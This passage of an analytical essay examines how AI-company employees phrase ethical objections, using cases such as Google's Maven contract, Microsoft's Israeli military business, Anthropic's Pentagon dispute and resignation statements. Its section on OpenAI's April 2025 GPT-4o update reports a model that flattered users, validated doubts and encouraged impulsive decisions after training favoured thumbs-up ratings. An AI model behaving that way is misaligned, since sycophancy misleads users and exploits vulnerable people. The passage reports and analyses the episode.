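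Google gave the staff less than they had asked for. The contract ran until March 2019. Another company then took over the work and planned to run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an executive's email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Google's new principles, published in June 2018, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, Asaro objected that countries disagree about those norms, so whether the principles would have forbidden Maven depended on who interpreted them.

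In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights. Their argument is also a moral one, and it supports working with a democratic government's armed forces.

Google staff objected to a Pentagon contract again in 2026, but they had much less power than in 2018, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Openly moral language had stopped working because the company's plans and its staff's bargaining position had changed, not because of the language itself.

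### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, as the company admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. Software scores a model's answers using several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, where users tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

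Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Expert testers talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. None of the formal tests for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and what it called "subjective flags", and it released the update based on the test results.

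Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily, and that the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

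OpenAI gives a less definite account of what the testers raised. It says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but testers didn't explicitly flag it in hands-on testing, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true. Staff may have named the problem in Slack while the people deciding on the launch heard mainly that something was wrong with the tone. If so, the word "sycophancy" was missing from the launch discussion, where it could have made the most difference.

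There is no public evidence that the testers were morally mute. Their job was to judge tone, and "felt off" may have been exactly what they thought. But an employee who believes that a chatbot takes advantage of lonely users may have the same kind of evidence, an impression from long conversations. She could call the model manipulative instead of slightly off, which would at least tell the decision-makers what was at stake, but she would still have no figure to set against the A/B test. A launch process, like a safety framework, can give more weight to harms that are measurable.

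OpenAI's choice also looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked in April. Testers may often find something slightly off in a new model, and a company that postponed the launch each time might release very little. Outsiders don't know how many earlier doubts like this turned out not to matter.

Users complained as soon as the update was public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who jokingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good idea and got the reply that it had potential. On Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The users' complaint resembled the testers', but the users were customers, complained in public, and had far more conversations to point to.

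The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI announced several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch.
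- It would block launches on the strength of proxy measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It might let volunteers try some updates early, and it would publish known limitations even for small updates.

The second change matters most for moral muteness because it lets staff stop a launch without first turning their worry into a number. OpenAI also used moral language in a document about product testing, writing that it had "a responsibility" to adapt because so many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

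The commercial pressure remained. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT after GPT-5 was released in August 2025, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Both facts suggest that OpenAI would face a hard decision the next time its testers objected to a model that did well on usage figures, though neither shows that it overruled them again.

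Staff at OpenAI had argued about dependence more openly when less of the company's business was at stake. In 2020 they debated Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on suicide and eating disorders. She and others considered Replika's use of it risky, while colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had less business to lose by ending one customer's access than by holding back its own main product, though reports don't establish that the staff debate caused the split.

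### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft staff made a broad moral demand, and the company acted on a much narrower complaint. No Azure for Apartheid, a group organized by current and former employees, wanted Microsoft to end its business with the Israeli military. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, had risen steeply after the war in Gaza began. In April, after a protest at the company's 50th anniversary event, two employees emailed thousands of colleagues to call for an end to Israeli government contracts.

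In May Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. The company also conceded that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

A few days later, staff noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. According to The Intercept (2025), emails with the word "Palestinian" or a misspelled "Palestine" still went through, as did those that mentioned Israel. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said employees had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues, and that the company was trying to limit such messages to people who had opted in. The protest group accused Microsoft of censorship and retaliation (Nolan, 2025, *Microsoft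 is reducing ‘politically focused emails’ after employees discovered messages mentioning ‘Palestine,’*).

Shaw's reason supports a limit on mass emails, but it doesn't explain why the filter also caught ordinary messages, as The Intercept found. The filter was crude, and anyone who learned how it worked could get round it. Still, it affected some ways of objecting more than others. If an employee wrote to her manager that Microsoft was complicit in genocide, the email might have taken hours to arrive. Judging by the reported tests, an email saying "our Israeli contract may breach our terms of service" would not have been delayed.

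On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes a system that let officers collect and play back millions of calls a day. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. Later that month, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters. The New Arab reported that about a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests.

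On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He gave several kinds of reason in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. He also called privacy "a fundamental right" and said that protecting it was good for business because customers need to trust the company.

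Compliance language seems to have worked after moral language failed, but the evidence had also changed. Microsoft's earlier review had not led to a cutoff. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company said it couldn't get without looking at a customer's data. An employee who alleged a breach of the terms in May would probably have failed for lack of proof, however carefully she worded the allegation.

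Some people inside the company may have known more. Senior staff worried that employees at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters about Unit 8200's use of Azure, according to Davies and Abraham. Their sources said the inquiry had examined whether some of those employees felt torn between Microsoft and the Israeli military. People who support a project have no moral worry to restate as a risk, and their silence can keep others from learning of a reason to worry.

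The staff campaign may also have mattered, since it had made the subject hard for executives to ignore before The Guardian's report appeared. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions concerns from employees, shareholders and the public. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups had also asked the company, in a letter they later made public, to suspend business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. No document shows how much weight Microsoft gave to each of these pressures.

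The cutoff left most of the relationship in place. According to the summary Microsoft published in June 2026, the company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. The summary also cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. If it did, the surveillance may have continued with little interruption. The decision therefore makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as a way to reduce expected harm, even though Smith announced it as enforcing a contract.

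Microsoft has since added a channel where employees can report, anonymously if they choose, concerns about how it develops and deploys technology when they believe a practice may violate company policy. Someone who suspects mass surveillance can use it easily, but someone who thinks Microsoft shouldn't serve this military at all would have to find a policy that doing so violates. A year after the encampment, organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut ties, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). One of them described the protest as standing up to "say what is right".

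### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In the Anthropic dispute, the company raised the objection and its customer, the Defense Department, made the decision. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and the department was using its chatbot Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States.

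Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two exceptions in different terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), published on 26 February 2026, he argued against autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a human. He added that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

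He argued against domestic surveillance on moral and political grounds rather than legal ones, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, this was legal only because the law had not caught up. He concluded that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

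Amodei's reliability argument may be meant literally, rather than as a moral objection restated as a risk. He has more or less indicated that he might not object to the weapons if they worked and there was proper oversight. He also offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, which would make little sense if he opposed them in principle. He said the department had not accepted the offer. An Anthropic employee who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill a person would find only part of that view in the statement.

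The argument against surveillance is also limited, because Amodei supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence. His objection protects Americans but does less for a foreigner whose calls an American agency records. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country. Both companies describe a basic liberty, but Anthropic based its case on democracy and Microsoft on privacy, which affects who benefits.

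The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Parnell said such surveillance was illegal, while Amodei said some of it was legal. The two sides also disagreed about who should set limits on the military's use. An elected government has a fair argument that a contractor shouldn't limit its lawful operations. Anthropic replied in a later statement that it claimed no role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

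Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to remove Anthropic from the department's systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the exceptions. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. President Trump then announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and the defence secretary announced the supply chain designation.

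OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it respected the same two limits, but OpenAI worded them differently. The published terms allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and department policy. This turned a moral limit into a compliance one, and the department accepted it. Amodei had already described the weakness of limits tied to the law, which is that they forbid nothing the law allows. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. The wording alone does not explain the deal, since relations between Anthropic and the administration were already much worse than OpenAI's.

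Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees publicly sided with Anthropic in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Her complaint was partly about the process, so a colleague could agree with her without opposing all military work. The revised surveillance terms suggest that criticism had some effect, though staff, customers and the press all applied pressure in the same few days.

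Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*) by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). The ruling supported restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further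 appeal.

The judges ruled on the government's powers, so neither decision settles whether Anthropic's limits were right. The dispute shows that a company can lose heavily by openly refusing a government on moral grounds, and that it can keep refusing for at least seven months.

### The four decisions compared

The table separates objections that received different answers or used different wording.

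| Objection | Wording | Channel | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Maven | Moral, with a business case added | Internal complaints, then an open letter | Press coverage and academics | Google let the contract end and made a pledge, which it dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI's testers on GPT-4o | The model "felt" off | Testing before launch | None known | OpenAI launched the update |
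| ChatGPT users on GPT-4o | Too flattering | Public posts | Widespread complaints | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its launch rules |
| Microsoft staff on all Israeli military business | Moral (complicity in apartheid and genocide) | Protests and mass emails | Press, shareholders and rights groups | Microsoft kept most of the business |
| The Guardian's report on stored phone calls | Mass surveillance, which breached Microsoft's terms | Newspaper report, then a company review | The same groups, with new evidence | Microsoft cut off some services |
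| Anthropic on autonomous weapons | Mainly reliability | Contract talks, then a public statement | Government threats against Anthropic, support from rivals' staff | The department refused the limit and blacklisted Anthropic |
| Anthropic on domestic surveillance | Democratic values | The same | The same | The same |

In every case, something else changed along with the wording. When Microsoft acted on a breach of its terms, it also had better evidence than before and had to give up much less business than the protesters wanted. When OpenAI listened to its users after overruling its testers, the complaint had become public and far more people were making it. Anthropic's two arguments come closest to a fair comparison, since the same man made both to the same customer on the same day. But the department rejected them together because it objected to a supplier setting any such limits, so its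 answer is little evidence of which argument was better.

Staff leverage also varied. Google's employees in 2018 could threaten the company's reputation and its ability to hire, and some of them left. Later Google employees who objected to similar work had less leverage. A researcher might conclude that moral language works from the 2018 letter alone, or that it doesn't from the 2026 protest alone.

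Four cases are enough to disprove some generalizations, but not to show how often either approach works or how much the wording mattered in any of them. Google ended the contract after receiving an objection in openly moral language, so such language doesn't always prevent action. Restating an ethical worry as a risk doesn't guarantee success either, since the Defense Department was no more willing to accept an argument about reliability than one about democracy.

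These cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because people outside the companies only know about them through leaks, protests and public statements. If a safety researcher writes a risk memo and her manager fixes the problem, no newspaper reports it. Anyone relying on public disputes may therefore overestimate the need for press exposure and underestimate how well restating an ethical worry as a risk works inside a company.

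OpenAI could provide better evidence than any of these disputes provide. In May 2025 it promised to block launches based on testers' judgments, even when the measurements looked good. If it published how many launches it has since delayed for that reason, and how many it allowed despite testers' doubts, outsiders could start to see how often unquantified worries change decisions.

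## What employees say when they leave or go public

If AI staff restate moral worries as risks mainly to persuade their managers, they should use moral language again once they have no manager to persuade. Open letters and resignation statements offer a rough test. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published several between May 2024 and October 2026, and most still read largely as warnings about risk. The writers tend to use moral words for how a company behaves and risk language for what the technology might do.

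### Six public statements

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, relies most heavily on risk and process language. Its 13 signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Not to use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns".
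- To give staff an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization.
- To support a culture of open criticism.
- Not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories no longer had to convince a line manager, but they had to convince executives and lawmakers. A company is more likely to promise protection for risk-related criticism than for moral complaints in general. The signatories used "risk" broadly enough to include inequality. An employee who objected to training on books without consent could perhaps have used the promised channel, but only by calling the lack of consent a risk.

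Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), had resigned a few weeks earlier. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TechYes' *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*, he said that the company had given his team low priority and too little computing power. These complaints are about management, but he gave them a moral basis by writing that OpenAI was shouldering "an enormous responsibility on behalf of all of humanity".

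Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he posted on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed "the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

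"Gambling with our lives" describes both a risk and a wrong, because Coxon was accusing the companies of staking something that belonged to other people. An expected-loss estimate would leave out the wrong. Most of his other language was about danger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

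David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". "Care" can mean a moral concern or an engineering standard, and Robinson mostly discussed the engineering standard. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow planning. He argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, which grow in scale as systems become more capable. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

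Two researchers who left in February 2026 used more personal language. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, whose resignation letter described "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). According to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), he had seen these pressures in himself, in the organization and in wider society. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the world was "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons. This is close to a moral confession, but the quoted passages don't name a decision that Anthropic should have made differently.

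Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific. In a New York Times essay, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and compared the company's path to Facebook's. She argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor". KFGO reports that she had "deep reservations" about the advertising strategy because of its "potential for manipulating users". Her worry resembles the one about lonely users, since people who confide in a chatbot give an advertiser more to exploit. She names a practice, the people it affects and what would be wrong with it, but still describes the manipulation as a possibility.

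The table sorts some of the main expressions. The sorting is a matter of judgment, because words such as "care" and "manipulating" fit more than one column.

| Statement | Moral words | Risk words | Words about process or management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Holding companies "accountable" | "Risk-related concerns", human extinction | Anonymous reporting, no retaliation |
| Leike, May 2024 | "Responsibility" | "Dangerous" | "Safety culture and processes" |
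| Sharma, February 2026 | "What matters most" | "In peril" | "Pressures" within the organization |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | "Manipulating users" | "Potential" | Advertising strategy |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Not "acting responsibly", "gambling with our lives" | "Could kill us all" | A "race" between companies |
| Robinson, October 2026 | "Care" | Failures whose scale "is growing" | Redundancy, planning, staffing |

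For worries about catastrophe, the persistence of risk words is no surprise, because they already express most of what the speaker thinks is wrong.

Training on writers' work without their consent is a better test, because that worry is hard to express as a risk. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Suchir Balaji, a former researcher, accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. Balaji was free to say that OpenAI had wronged the writers, but the accusation that made news was a legal one. He may have thought that the law was the main issue. A claim of lawbreaking is also easier for a newspaper to report and for a court to use, so staff may have reasons to restate an ethical worry as a legal one even after they leave.

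### What they had said inside

A resignation statement can be evidence of moral muteness only if the employee had said something different, or nothing, at work. Outsiders can read the statement but know very little about what the employee said at work.

Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that Leike and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed for a long time before they reached a "breaking point". His worry had reached people who could act on it, but they had other priorities. Nothing in this account suggests that plainer moral language would have changed their minds.

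Robinson describes a silence that came more from lack of time than from fear or tact. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. An employee in that position can report a failed test because the launch process includes a step for it, but she may never get a chance to say that the whole company is moving too fast.

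Robinson had more official opportunities to write about safety than almost anyone at OpenAI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on his resignation, says that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Those documents cover models and their safeguards, but his public complaint was about the company's people and habits, which capability thresholds don't measure.

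Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". A compliance team couldn't have investigated this, since it hadn't happened yet. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

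Objecting internally can also be risky. The same week Hitzig's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Whichever account is right, colleagues who knew only that she was fired after opposing the release might have become more careful about objecting.

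### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Citing a post on the online forum LessWrong, it also reports that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

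After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would remove them from its standard paperwork and release most former employees. AIWI counts only five publicly confirmed releases, though people who are released have no particular reason to announce it. Gwern, an independent writer, says former staff remained under pressure because, as of July 2025, OpenAI had not given up its power to stop them from selling their equity.

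These agreements explain former employees' silence better than their choice of words. "OpenAI neglects safety" disparages the company about as much as "OpenAI is doing wrong", so anyone bound by one would have had to avoid both statements. Warning that AI in general might cause a catastrophe would have been safer, because it criticizes nobody in particular. The terms may therefore have encouraged former staff to discuss the technology's dangers and leave out what their employer had done.

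But the old agreements can't be the main reason Hitzig and Robinson relied heavily on risk and process words, because both wrote well after OpenAI announced the change and criticized the company by name.

OpenAI's staff also faced limits on what they could publish while they worked there. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that can do most things humans can. He said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 on much friendlier terms, also expected to have more freedom to publish after leaving.

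### People who agreed and stayed

Some employees speak publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

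Few employers would expect a senior scientist to say such things about their products. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so what Hubinger and Marks said fit the company's stated values. Mayer and colleagues found that moral arguments are most welcome when they do. Both men are also senior. A new employee, or one worried about authors' consent, might not feel as free to speak.

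Hubinger and Coxon both worked for Anthropic and described the same danger in the same week, but only Coxon, who had resigned, made a moral accusation against the company. He said it was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", even though it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Hubinger may privately agree with Coxon and feel unable to say so while Anthropic employs him, but it is at least as likely that he still works there because he doesn't agree. People who conclude that their company is doing something wrong are more likely to quit than people who think it is doing its best in a bad situation. Departing staff would therefore use more moral language than colleagues who stay, even if everyone said exactly what they thought.

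Hubinger gave a 10% estimate and defended his employer, but left out any moral judgment. Newport, an outside reader, supplied one in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. He answered the estimate with "This Is Not Okay" and treated it and the defence together as an admission of wrongdoing. Readers who are ready to raise a moral question can do so even when a worry is stated as a risk.

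Staff also seem to disagree openly inside the labs. Meyer reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, used to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Those researchers evidently pressed their objections hard enough that someone had to step in, as the staff who debated Replika in 2020 had done. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, according to Nolan. They far outnumber the people who have resigned publicly, so resignation letters are a poor guide to how worried staff usually express themselves.

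Some serious disputes took place in private. In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote secret memos to three other board members questioning whether Sam Altman was fit to run the company.

According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people "express fear privately". If he is right, they were more guarded in public than at work, the reverse of what one would expect if people softened their words mainly for managers. But Coxon was describing fear rather than moral conviction, and an executive could tell colleagues that AI might kill everyone without ever asking whether the company ought to be building it.

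### Views that hardened

Some employees who speak strongly when they leave had no worries to keep quiet about when they joined. Robinson was sceptical of predictions of doom when he joined OpenAI in 2023, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. After three years he could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong.

Josh Marshall, who wrote that article, also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". That would help explain why people who leave keep using risk language. Someone who has spent years writing safety reports may still think in those terms after resigning.

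Leaving can also change how people remember their time at the company. An employee who gives up a well-paid job needs a reason that justifies it, and may recall a vague early doubt as a firm objection. She would then seem more morally mute than she was. A dated email to her manager would be better evidence than her later account, but confidentiality rules usually keep such emails inside the company.

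Sceptics say that employees who leave over ethics do so once they have made enough money to afford it. 凤凰网 quotes one commenter who wanted everyone who quits an AI company over ethics to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Coxon's case does not fit this explanation well, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak was his alone.

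Money might affect who speaks out, even if everyone who does is sincere. A researcher who has already sold enough stock to live on risks less by speaking than a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa. If so, the public record overrepresents the moral views of financially secure employees.

### What the companies did next

In reply to Leike's statement, Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The company broke up the team Leike had helped lead, and within two weeks set up a board committee on safety and security. The committee's creation suggests that OpenAI took the criticism seriously, but the committee did not give the team the additional computing power it had asked for.

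Companies can also restate a complaint by answering the technical part and leaving the rest. OpenAI's answer to Robinson was mostly technical. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He listed stronger security for research and testing, training models to complete tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and better real-time monitoring. These are substantial promises, and some address the runaway agents that Robinson had written about. But he had also complained that staff had no time to think and no experience in industries where accidents are unacceptable, and closer monitoring of a model doesn't change either of those things.

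Larger changes followed in September and October 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. AI executives met President Trump and signed a nonbinding pledge to add safety controls. OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model the week Robinson's essay appeared.

The resignations explain at most part of this. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. The letter from 1,300 employees and the breach of Hugging Face's systems came before Coxon's post, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate such incidents. Still, Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within days, which may have made it harder for executives to say nothing.

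A public warning can draw attention without making a request that anyone can grant. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Coxon did urge his former colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Hitzig made a narrower complaint that gave OpenAI a definite choice about advertising. Among the engineers whom Widder, Zhen and colleagues interviewed, narrow concerns were easier to resolve than challenges to a company's goals, and going public doesn't remove the difficulty of challenging those goals.

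### Larger collections of cases

AIWI has collected 22 cases of people in AI and big technology companies who raised concerns, six of them named and 16 anonymous. In all six named cases, the person raised the concern internally first and then outside the company, and the case ended with some change at the company. Jack Poulson, for instance, spent about a month asking questions inside Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned. Google later dropped the project. The collection also includes Kokotajlo, Frances Haugen and Timnit Gebru.

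Every case led to some change, but that change can be very small. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features and kept the product on sale. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still unemployed. AIWI picked its cases from more than 70, using public information, and did not ask the companies for their side. People are also more likely to hear about whistleblowers who achieved something, so a collection of well-known names will leave out many who achieved nothing.

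The 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI finds these concerns "more operationally specific" than the named ones. In one case, people at OpenAI said the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. They had no manager to persuade, but they still used the language of process. They were speaking to a journalist, who would find it hard to print a moral judgment from an unnamed source and needed facts to check, such as a testing schedule that a second source could confirm.

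Anonymous sources also have to worry about being caught. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. A source who fears such a search has a reason to avoid any phrase she has used at work, including a moral one that colleagues would recognize.

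Beri and Baker (2026) looked beyond technology in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020, and gathered details of each case from interviews and news reports. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while money played a part for 27%. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; the range reflects cases where the facts were unclear.

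Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, compared with all six of AIWI's whistleblowers. By their last report, more than 80% had gone to someone outside the organization. This fits the idea that people turn to someone new when those they first told don't act.

The study records people's motives, though, not the words they used to report what they had seen. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%), which already have legal names. An accountant might report a fraud because she thinks stealing from pensioners is wrong, but never need to say so. Moral motives can therefore be very common among whistleblowers even if their reports rarely use moral language.

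Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases, and includes only people whose reports succeeded. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so they had to guess less than AI safety researchers do. Beri and Baker also gathered information on colleagues who had chosen not to report, to understand how they differed from those who did, but left it out of the published dataset because it was too sparse and imprecise.
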